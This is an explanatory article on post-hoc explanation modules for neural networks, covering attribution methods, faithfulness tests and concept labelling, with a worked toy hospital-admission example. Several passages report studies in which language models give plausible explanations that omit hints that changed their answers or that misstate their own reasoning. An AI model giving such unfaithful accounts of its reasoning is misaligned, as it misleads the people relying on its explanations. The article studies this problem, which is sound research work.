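# Post-hoc explanation modules for deep learning models: explaining a recommendation by learned features and similar past cases

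## What is an explanation module?

An explanation module is a separate component, attached to a trained neural network, that explains the network's outputs. The network, called the *base model*, takes in a chest X-ray, a loan application or a patient's record and produces a recommendation. Once the base model has made a recommendation about a patient, the module might name the features the model responded to, retrieve similar past patients, or write a sentence of justification. Researchers call such explanations *post-hoc* ("after the fact") because the base model runs exactly as it would without the module.

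Explanation modules are part of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), a field that grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s, as neural networks spread into everyday decisions and governments became interested in requiring explanations by law. Most of the people who want the explanations did not build the network. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, Gunning (2016) listed questions users ask about a recommendation, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" Because of how it computes, a trained network does not provide answers to these questions.

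### From an input to a recommendation

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in *layers* of simple units, or neurons. A unit takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds the results and a constant (the *bias*), and passes the sum through a non-linear function. The output is the unit's *activation*. For example, a unit might have weights 2 and −1, a bias of −1, and the common non-linear function that replaces negative sums with zero. Inputs of 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, so the activation is 1. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 − 1 = −3, so the activation is 0. "Activation" can also mean the list of numbers a layer produces for one input.

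Training runs the network over many examples with known answers and gradually adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs come close to those answers. In the process, the inner units come to respond to patterns that help with the task, called *learned features*. A feature can correspond to a single unit or to a direction in the activations, which is a particular weighted mix of many units. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes older networks as typically having three layers: the input features, one hidden layer of learned features, and the output. Deep networks have many hidden layers and can learn features from raw data such as the pixels of an image. In a typical classifier, the last layer computes a score for each possible output as a weighted sum of the final hidden layer's activations, plus a bias. The recommendation is the output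 with the highest score, or the one whose score clears a threshold.

An engineer can print out every weight and activation in this calculation, but the numbers are not labelled with what they mean. Training pushes the outputs towards the right answers, but it does not push each unit to stand for one thing that people have a word for. In May 2024 Anthropic, the company that develops the language model Claude, described the inner state of its model as "a long list of numbers" without a clear meaning, in which each concept spreads over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts. The non-linear functions also mean that how much one activation matters can depend on the others, so a large weight in the middle of the network does not by itself identify an important input.

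Researchers can name some of the features a model has learned. Anthropic used a technique called dictionary learning, which looks for patterns of activation that recur across many contexts, to extract millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese or Russian text and in a photograph. When the researchers turned that feature up and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model does and doesn't just accompany mentions of the bridge. But Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that these features were a small subset of those the model had learned, and that knowing the features does not reveal how the model uses them. To explain a particular recommendation, someone still has to work out which of the named features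 made a difference to it.

### Where a module attaches and what it returns

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanation methods by whether they trace an output back to parts of the input, cases in the training data, or components inside the network. These are roughly the places where an explanation module can attach.

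A module with access only to a model's inputs and outputs has to change the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion covers one patch of an image with a grey square, runs the network again and records how much the prediction changes. A big change means the patch is important. This takes at least one extra run for every feature tested, and it can miss features that matter only in combination because it changes them one at a time. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, makes many copies of the input with different features switched off, runs the model on all of them and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients give the importance of each feature. Neither method needs access to the network's internals, so both work on a model available only through a company's web interface.

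A module attached to an inner layer reads the activations directly. It can also change them, for instance by setting one to zero and observing the effect on the output. This requires the network's weights, which an outside user often does not have. It also raises the naming problem, since a finding that unit 212 was decisive is not useful until someone works out what unit 212 responds to.

The third place is the training data, where explanations take the form of past cases. The most direct method removes one case from the data, retrains the network and checks whether the output changes. Because this requires retraining for every case, many later methods only approximate it. Searching the records for cases similar to the current one takes less computation because it requires no retraining. The *twin systems* of Keane and Kenny do this by pairing a network that predicts with a retrieval system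 that explains.

Zhang and colleagues argue that all these methods share a few techniques (altering something and observing the effect, following gradients, fitting a linear approximation) and differ mainly in perspective. This looks right mathematically, but the perspective matters a good deal to the person who receives the explanation. A doctor can check a statement about low oxygen against the chart, but can check a past case only by asking whether the earlier patient was really like the current one.

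Where a module attaches to the model also doesn't determine what the user sees. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes a system from Raytheon BBN that answered questions about images and gave several kinds of explanation together. Its builders had matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so the system could turn activations into a sentence such as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". It also highlighted the regions of the image tied to the most influential neurons, retrieved supporting cases from its training data, and gave reasons for rejecting the alternatives. More recent modules turn activations into prose without a hand-made list of concepts. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for turning Claude's activations into text that anyone can read.

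### Explaining afterwards or building it in

A developer who wants explanations can use an *interpretable* model, in which the calculation is itself the explanation. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the path through those questions explains the output. A rule list checks if-then statements in order until one applies. A post-hoc module's explanation can differ from the way the base model reached its output, so the module needs to be tested for *faithfulness*, which is how closely the two match.

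The usual argument for accepting that risk is accuracy. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the agency's call for research proposals, asserted an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. Gunning and Aha repeat the point with a graph they describe as notional, which illustrates the supposed trade-off but plots no measurements. Any loss in accuracy from using an interpretable model has to be measured for each task. A more practical argument is that often the network already exists and people rely on it, and a module can be added without rebuilding it.

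DARPA began planning its programme in 2015, published the call in August 2016 and launched the work in May 2017. Eleven teams built systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The call set out three strategies. *Deep explanation* meant changing deep networks so that they learn features people can understand, or adding a component that generates explanations. *Interpretable models* meant replacing the network with something more structured, such as a rule list or a model of causes. *Model induction* meant treating any model as a black box, experimenting on it and inferring a simpler model that approximates its behaviour, as LIME does.

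Deep explanation includes both built-in and post-hoc methods. Retraining a network to have cleaner features is built-in, because it changes the base model. Under the same heading, DARPA also suggested borrowing from image-captioning systems and training "a second deep network to generate explanations", without explicitly identifying the semantic features of the original network. This second network is an explanation module in the full sense. It learns what good explanations look like, but nothing in the proposal as stated requires it to pick the features that the first network used, and such modules have had this difficulty ever since. Under model induction, DARPA went further and raised the possibility of using story generation to "rationalize" (DARPA's quotation marks) plausible explanations of a system's reasoning.

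Several teams used an additional network to produce explanations. Gunning and Aha report that the University of California, Berkeley group trained extra deep-learning models to give post-hoc explanations, and that Oregon State University trained a separate explanation network for each decision-making network. The programme planned to judge the explanations mostly by how satisfied users were, how well they performed a task and whether they trusted the system when they should. It also planned to measure the accuracy of the underlying models, but an explanation can misdescribe even an accurate model. Another planned test was whether users could predict the system's decisions in new situations. This addresses the problem indirectly, since users with a false picture of the system will tend to predict its decisions badly.

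### How the system got there, and why the answer is good

A doctor who asks why the system recommends admission may want to know how the system reached that recommendation or why admission is right for this patient. Keane and Kenny call the first kind of explanation *transparency* and the second *justification*, terms they take from a 2005 review by Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt.

Early AI systems reasoned by explicit rules and could print a trace of the steps they had taken, which made transparency fairly easy. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) pointed out that such a trace, translated into English, describes what the program did but not why that was reasonable. Programmers needed the knowledge behind the rules only to write the program, so they never put it in the code. A trained network is harder to explain on both counts, because its trace is a mass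 of unnamed numbers and no programmer ever knew the reasons for its weights.

Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt (2008), in *Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner*, illustrate both transparency and justification with a system for hospital wards that recognised situations by comparing them with stored ones. For transparency, the screen displayed the links between the new situation and the old one, such as the same nurse in the same role. For justification, a user could ask why two items counted as a match. The system would explain, for example, that it rated 10:02 and 10:40 as 95% similar within a working day that ran from 09:50 to 16:10. (The correct figure is 90%. The error arose because the system stored clock times as whole numbers, a flaw they acknowledge in a footnote.) They add that justification is often preferable, because a reasoning trace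 may not be enough for the user and can even do harm. That may well be so, but their system also had a trace that users could check the justification against.

Keane and Kenny see a similarity between the old distinction and a newer one between transparency and post-hoc interpretability, which supplies a rationale or evidence after the fact. The two distinctions don't match exactly, because "post-hoc" describes when an explanation is produced, not which of the doctor's two questions it answers. If a module attributes the recommendation to low blood oxygen, the same words could be a claim about the network, which is false if the network ignored the oxygen reading, or a reason to admit the patient. Dangerously low oxygen is a good reason to admit the patient whatever the network did with the reading.

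### A toy model

As an example, we can work through a small network by hand. It recommends that a hospital admit a patient if the patient's score is at least 2. Its earlier layers produce three learned features: low blood oxygen, improvement since yesterday, and portable scanner used.

Real networks do pick up on things like the scanner. Staff bring portable X-ray machines to patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department, so the use of one carries information about the patient without being a symptom. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines. A network could identify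 which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Zech and colleagues could not fully establish what else set the hospitals' images apart. They did show that widening the gap in pneumonia rates between the two training hospitals improved results at those hospitals but not in Indiana, as one would expect if the network was using the origin of the image as a shortcut.

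In the toy model a patient arrives for whom the activations of the three features are 2 for low blood oxygen, 1 for improvement since yesterday and 3 for portable scanner used. The weights in the final layer are 1.5, −0.5 and 0.1, in the same order, and there is no bias. The score is the sum of each activation times its weight:

2 × 1.5 + 1 × (−0.5) + 3 × 0.1 = 2.8

The score clears the threshold of 2, and the network recommends admission.

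## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is faithful?

The toy hospital network recommended admission with a score of 2.8. Low blood oxygen contributed 3.0 to the score, improvement since yesterday −0.5 and the portable scanner 0.3. Suppose a second network is identical except that the weights for oxygen and the scanner are swapped. For the same patient it computes 2 × 0.1 + 1 × (−0.5) + 3 × 1.5 = 4.2, so it also recommends admission. If an explanation module attached to this second network gives "low blood oxygen" as the reason, a doctor will probably find that convincing. But the explanation is wrong, because the network would have recommended admission based on the scanner alone. The accurate explanation, "portable scanner used", would probably make the doctor think something is broken.

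In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. For the second network, "low blood oxygen" is a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and "portable scanner used" is faithful but implausible. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

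They also want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, because people who rate an explanation can only compare it with their own reasoning. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, describe the same difficulty with *heatmaps*, which colour the parts of an image by importance. When a heatmap looks strange, the viewer cannot tell whether the network relied on the wrong part of the image, or relied on the right part and the explanation method misreported it.

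### Why there is no answer key

In the toy model, an explanation can be checked against the arithmetic. For a real network, nobody has a list of named contributions to check against, and anyone who had one would not need the module. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by predicting something that should happen if the explanation is faithful and checking whether it does. A failed prediction counts against the explanation, but a successful one doesn't settle the matter, because an unfaithful explanation might have passed the same test.

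Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a method that explains two nearly identical inputs quite differently, even though the model gives them the same output. That one pair is evidence against the method, but showing that the method is faithful would require checking a huge number of pairs. Refutations are not conclusive either, because each assumes something about what a faithful explanation would do, and some of these assumptions have turned out to be doubtful. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that an explanation simplifies the model and so will be wrong about some inputs. They would rather measure how faithful a method is, and on which models and inputs, than keep proving that methods are not perfectly faithful.

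Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics for explanation quality from 362 publications into 41 groups. The best-known tests of faithfulness fall into five kinds.

### Scrambling the network

If an explanation depends on what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on popular heatmap methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network.

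The plain gradient method, which scores each pixel by how much a small change to it would change the output, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which builds a coarser heatmap from one of the network's later layers. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same heatmap even when every weight was random. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained network.

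Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. In its maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had been randomized, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the output, were scrambled almost immediately. Someone judging by eye could easily have missed the change.

One test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and checks whether the heatmap changes. If it stays the same, it cannot be showing what the network learned. If it changes, that shows only that the explanation depends on the weights in some way. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that pure noise scores extremely well on this test, because two unrelated noise patterns never resemble each other. The paper also argues that a faithful heatmap should keep some of its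 structure when the upper layers are randomized. For example, if the intact lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot use it, so the heatmap should still not highlight it.

That argument does not excuse a heatmap that survives the randomization of every layer. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the test depend on the task, and that on specially built images Guided Backpropagation passes as well. The 2018 results remain good evidence against choosing heatmaps by how convincing they look. They are weaker evidence about which method is best. (The same test works for modules that retrieve past cases, with the list of cases taking the place of the heatmap.)

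### Removing the features said to matter

Removal tests check whether the features named in an explanation affect the network's output. In the original toy network, setting the oxygen activation to zero lowers the score from 2.8 to −0.2, below the threshold of 2, so the network no longer recommends admission. Setting the scanner activation to zero lowers the score only to 2.5, so the recommendation stays the same. *Comprehensiveness* measures how far the output falls when the tester deletes the features named in the explanation, and *sufficiency* measures how far it falls when the tester keeps only those features.

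Zeroing a feature is harmless in the toy model, but a photograph with most of its pixels blanked out is unlike anything a network saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier was right 76.68% of the time on ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from the images being unlike its training data.

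Their remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the pixels a method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains new networks from scratch and measures the loss of accuracy. They tested 18 ways of estimating importance on three large image collections. The plain gradient method, Guided Backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random. The only methods that clearly beat random choice computed gradient heatmaps for many noisy copies of the image, then averaged the squares of the heatmaps or took their variance. Averaging the heatmaps without squaring them, as the popular SmoothGrad method does, was worse than using a single heatmap.

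Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, suggest a possible reason for that last result. Common image networks respond to pixel-level detail, so a method that smooths this detail away gives a more readable picture, but of a slightly different function from the one the network computes.

Retraining also creates a problem, because the new network is not the one the explanation was about. If the same information appears in two places and the original network used only one, a retrained network can use the other when the first is deleted. Accuracy then stays high, which makes a correct explanation look wrong. The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the answer, for example when deleting a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole.

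Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) try to avoid both the strange inputs and the leak in *F-Fidelity*. They fine-tune a copy of the network on inputs with random parts missing, then never delete more during the test than the copy has been trained to handle. EVAL-X, an evaluator for networks that select important features, also trains with random deletions. To check the metric, they corrupted a good explanation method by known amounts and tested whether the metric ranked the versions correctly. F-Fidelity did this better than earlier metrics on images, text and time series. Ordinary removal sometimes rated random explanations above ones that matched the known answer. The fine-tuned copy still differs slightly from the original network, but it is probably closer than one trained from scratch.

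Researchers can run a similar test on learned features inside a network. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the features with a formula from game theory, on 116 features of a language model. The importance SHAP assigned to a feature correlated only moderately with the effect of altering that feature in the model, at 0.26 for a linear classifier built on the features and 0.28 for a small neural network. SHAP did not reliably indicate whether a feature pushed the output up or down. The linear classifier's own weights indicated direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

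### Planting a known cause

Researchers can test explanations on a task built so that they know what the model has to use. Hooker and colleagues generated data with sixteen features, only four of which carried any information about the answer, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the twelve useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the top-ranked features without retraining the model, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model after deleting features, accuracy did not change until all twelve useless features were gone.

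*Revisiting Sanity Checks* ran a similar test on pictures that each contained several objects. One network learned to identify the digit in a picture and another the shape, so a correct heatmap had to highlight a different object for each network, even on the same picture. Both the plain gradient method and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object. *XAI-Units* (2025) turns this approach into a benchmark modelled on software unit tests, which are small checks with known right answers.

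For language models, the planted cause is often a hint in the question. The tester confirms that the hint changes the model's answer and then checks whether the model's explanation mentions the hint. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.225 on this measure and Gemma-4-12B scored 0.120. A score of 1 would mean that a model's explanations always mentioned the hint.

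Failing this test is the closest thing to proof that an explanation is unfaithful, because the explanation omits a cause that the tester planted and saw affect the model's output. A pass is less conclusive because planted causes tend to be cruder than those a network learns on its own. A module that reports an obvious hint might still miss something like the hospital shortcut that Zech and colleagues found in chest X-rays. Hints are also becoming less useful as a test, because they change newer models' outputs less often.

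### Changing one real-world concept

Doctors and loan officers usually want explanations in terms of concepts rather than pixels or words. To test such explanations, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect (the food, service, ambiance or noise) changed and everything else stayed the same. In their example, a four-star review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter becomes a two-star review when the lobster is changed to terrible. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts.

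The test runs a model on both versions of a review and subtracts one output from the other:

actual effect = output for the edited review − output for the original review

The explanation method has to predict this effect, and its error is the average distance between the predicted and the actual effects. For BERT, a language model trained to predict star ratings, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, compared with 1.84 for human ratings.

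Most of the leading methods performed worse than a simple baseline, which finds a different real review with the desired combination of aspects and uses the model's output for that review as its prediction. The comparison was not entirely even, because the baseline was given the change to predict and several of the other methods were not. The result is still striking for explanation by past cases, since the baseline itself relies on finding a suitable case.

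Human editors may change more than they mean to. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an explicit causal model of how each text is produced. Their three datasets consist of medical self-reports, job applications and interviews with nurses about workplace violence. To change an applicant's gender, for instance, they let the change affect education and work experience as the model specifies, then have GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template. They know exactly what changed because they wrote the rules, but the rules and the texts are artificial.

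They scored eight methods on five models. One of their measures, *order-faithfulness*, is the share of comparisons in which the method correctly predicts which of two changes has the larger effect on an output. Guessing would get roughly half right. The best method scored 0.74, with an average error of 0.34 in the size of the effects (0 is perfect). It was again a matching method, one that found similar texts using a network trained on the same task.

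In earlier work with CEBaB, having a language model write the edited text worked better than matching. On LIBERTy it did much worse, with an order-faithfulness of 0.49. Toker and colleagues suspect that language models imitate human editors well, which helped on CEBaB because human editors had written the reference edits. If so, the CEBaB result partly measured resemblance to people, the mistake Jacovi and Goldberg warned about.

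When a method fails a concept test, its statement about how much the concept matters is wrong, at least for the edits tested. A method could pass by predicting the effects of the listed concepts without describing any of the steps inside the network, and it might not cover a concept left off the list.

### Helping an observer predict the model

A doctor who learns that the network relied on blood oxygen should be better able to guess what it will recommend for a similar patient with normal oxygen. Mayne, Kang and colleagues turned this into a measure in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). An observer, in their case another language model, sees a question and the answer that the model under test gave. It then predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure, called *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG), is the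 share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the NSG is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. A negative value means the explanation misled them.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The questions in each pair differed in at most two features, and both came from real data where possible. The models explained their own answers, and every model's explanations helped observers predict its answers, with NSG between 11% and about 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. For instance, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take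 active measures when the numbers were equal, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models' explanations contained information about their own workings by replacing each one with an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The original explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher in every model family, which is evidence that they contained some such information. But the substitutes still achieved an NSG of 28% to 33%, roughly nine-tenths of the original benefit. A model can evidently do well on this test by giving sensible reasons for an answer, even without access to the computation that produced it. A high score therefore shows that an explanation is useful for prediction, but not that it describes how the model reached its output.

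A low score does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful either, because the observer may misread a good explanation or the model may answer inconsistently. Even an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question could have scored only 77.8%.

The observer must predict the model's output, not the correct answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a module that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, even though every explanation they saw was false.

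### How far the tests agree

Tests of faithfulness often disagree. Guided Backpropagation did badly when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights, but Binder and colleagues found that it beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients by a wide margin when they covered up parts of the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises earlier work in which several popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly with each other, and the method that ranked first on one metric often ranked last on another.

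Tests of written explanations show the same thing. In *A Removal Based Approach*, a prompting method meant to improve faithfulness raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on a concept test from 0.27 to 0.48, with wide margins of error, but cut its score for admitting to hints from 0.225 to 0.019. Without the prompting, both models tested had a negative NSG, whereas all 18 models in Mayne and colleagues' study had a positive one.

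Metrics that work in similar ways agree more. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on models that read documents, using 17 metrics and eight datasets. Several of the faithfulness metrics showed moderate to strong agreement, but two, monotonicity and infidelity, gave unreliable results. Occlusion scored as the most faithful method overall despite its simplicity. However, many faithfulness metrics somewhat favor occlusion because they also replace parts of the input and record how the output changes.

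Some of the disagreement between metrics would remain even if every metric worked perfectly. Suppose a network recommends admission when a patient has either low oxygen or a high fever, and this patient has both. An explanation that names only low oxygen gets a perfect score for sufficiency, because low oxygen alone is enough for admission. It gets the worst possible score for comprehensiveness, because the network would still recommend admission for the fever if the patient's oxygen were normal. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. In their view, "accurately reflects the model" doesn't specify what an explanation should be accurate about, and whoever picks a metric has to justify that choice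 by the explanation's purpose.

Researchers have tried this on the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, which have to state the principal reasons for the rejection. The law and the purpose of the notice determined some choices in one bank's proposed method and left others open. A hospital doctor who worries that the network is reacting to the scanner needs to know what it would have recommended for the same patient without that cue, and a removal or concept test comes closest to showing this. If the doctor wants to know when to expect mistakes with future patients, the observer test is more relevant.

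## Which learned features produced the recommendation?

An explanation module that names learned features must measure how much each feature contributed to the recommendation and describe what that feature responds to. The doctor gets a wrong reason if the module mislabels the feature that decided the case, or if it lists a correctly labeled feature that made no difference.

### Measuring contributions in the last layer

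In the toy hospital network, measuring is easy. A feature's *contribution* to the score is its activation times its weight in the final layer.

| Feature | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood oxygen | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | −0.2 |
| Improvement since yesterday | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.3 |
| Portable scanner used | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.5 |

The contributions add up to the score of 2.8. The portable-scanner feature has the highest activation of the three but contributes only about a tenth of the score, so a module that ranked features by activation would give the doctor the wrong reason.

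The last column comes from *ablation*, the removal test that sets a feature's activation to zero. In every row the score changes by exactly the feature's contribution, because the last layer only adds things up. The *gradient*, which is the rate at which the score rises as an activation rises, is just the weight here, so gradient times activation gives the contribution as well. (Some modules also use contributions to search for similar past patients.)

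### Measuring further inside the network

These measures come apart in earlier layers. Suppose the oxygen feature depends on two entries in the patient's record, a low reading from a finger sensor (*a*) and a low result from a blood test (*b*), and the network combines them so that either one is enough:

oxygen = 2 − max(0, 2 − a − b)

For this patient *a* and *b* are both 2, which gives an oxygen activation of 2, as before. If the module sets either one to zero, the activation is 2 − max(0, 0), which is still 2. Ablating one entry at a time therefore suggests that neither mattered. The gradient is also zero for both entries, because a small change to either has no effect. But if the module sets both to zero, the oxygen activation drops to 0 and the score to −0.2, so the two entries together supplied all the evidence for admission.

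Researchers use gradients and ablation on inner layers anyway, as estimates. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied both to a language model that had to answer "True" or "False" to factual statements. Their gradient ranking used the formula

sensitivity of feature i = average over statements of |∂M/∂fᵢ|

where *M* is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False", and *fᵢ* is the feature's activation. To ablate a group of features, they subtracted them from the layer's activations *h* and let the rest of the network run from the result:

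h′ = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here *dᵢ* is the feature's direction in the layer, and the sum runs over the features in the group. Gradients take little compute, since one backward pass gives the sensitivity to every feature for that input. Ablation needs a new run for each group, but it measures the change that ablating the group actually produces.

Zero can be an unusual value for a feature that is normally active. *Activation patching* instead uses the feature's activation from a run on a different input. In the toy case, the module would replace this patient's oxygen activation with that of a patient with normal oxygen and check whether the network still recommends admission.

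### LIME and Shapley values

For input features, such as the entries in a patient's record, the best-known measures are LIME and Shapley values. LIME fits a linear model to altered copies of the input and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. For the two oxygen entries, the coefficients depend on this weighting. The four possible copies are one with both entries, two with a single entry and one with neither. If all four have equal weight, each entry gets a coefficient of 1.5. If the copy with neither entry gets almost no weight, because it differs most from the original, both coefficients are close to zero.

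Shapley values, which SHAP borrows from game theory, come from adding the features one at a time, in every possible order:

Shapley value of feature i = average over all orders of (score just after adding i − score just before)

Whichever oxygen entry is added first raises the score by 3.0, and the other then adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each 1.5. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full score and the score with every feature missing. Calculating them exactly requires a lot of computation, since twenty features have more than a million combinations, so practical versions such as SHAP only estimate the values.

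A LIME explanation holds for one input and its close neighbours. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) warn in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that such explanations can contradict each other for two inputs of the same class. LIME explanations do avoid the problem of naming learned features, because they refer to entries in a patient's record, which already have names.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

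One way to name a unit is to compare where it responds in an image with where people see things. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of images with labels for more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. They ran every image through a trained network. For each unit they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of image locations, marked the regions above that level, and compared them with the regions people had labelled. The score is *intersection over union* (IoU), summed over the images:

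IoU = area where the unit is active and the concept is present ÷ area where at least one of these is true

The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest IoU, provided the score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size exceed it if they share about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed how many units got names but not which networks had more named units.

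They then asked people whether the names fitted. Among units in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the human-written names. In the first layer the figures were lower, at 37% and 82%, partly because the collection had too few words for simple patterns.

Some matches could be luck, since there were more than a thousand concepts to choose from. To check, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of one layer with random mixtures of them. The mixtures held the same information but matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. This is good evidence that single units in that network aligned with concepts more than arbitrary directions did.

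Labels still match unit activations only loosely. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, allow logical labels such as "(Cat AND White) OR Dog" and use a segmentation model to mark any concept the user types in. On a network trained to recognise places, the average IoU of their labels was 0.21 for the weakest range of activations and 0.08 for the strongest, so a module that names a unit because it fired strongly uses the label where it fits worst. Only about a fifth of the strongly activated area fell within the labelled regions, so the low IoU is not fully explained by strong activations covering small patches of large objects.

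*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises the more basic objection that network dissection shows that a unit is active where there are wheels, but does not test whether removing the unit would change how the network handles wheels.

### Concept directions

A concept may also correspond to a direction across many units. Kim and colleagues' method, *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors* (TCAV), lets the user choose the concept. To test whether stripes matter when a network recognizes zebras, the user collects pictures of striped things (30 pictures of a concept were sometimes enough) and a set of random pictures. The module runs both sets through the network, records the activations in one layer and trains a linear classifier on them to tell the sets apart. The *concept activation vector* **v** is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary,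 pointing towards the striped pictures.

The module then computes how fast the zebra score *h* rises as an image's activations move in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which *S* is positive. Even a random set of pictures yields some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

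"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV on networks trained with photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. Each photograph had a caption written on it, and how often the captions were correct varied between networks. Testing the networks on photographs without captions showed how much each one relied on the image, and TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who looked at heatmaps for the same networks correctly identified whether the image or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

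They also tried TCAV on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the score was high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight at grade 1.

Concepts that contribute very different amounts can get the same TCAV score. In the toy model, *S* is 0.1 for every patient for a direction that consists only of the scanner feature, and 1.5 for the oxygen feature. Both values are always positive, so both concepts get a perfect score of 1, although one contributes ten times as much as the other for this patient. Comparing the values of *S* only partly solves the problem because, as *Best of both worlds* (2021) points out, a high sensitivity does not measure how large a role the direction played in a decision. *S* can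 also be zero for an input that played a role, such as the finger-sensor reading in the example above, where either oxygen entry was enough.

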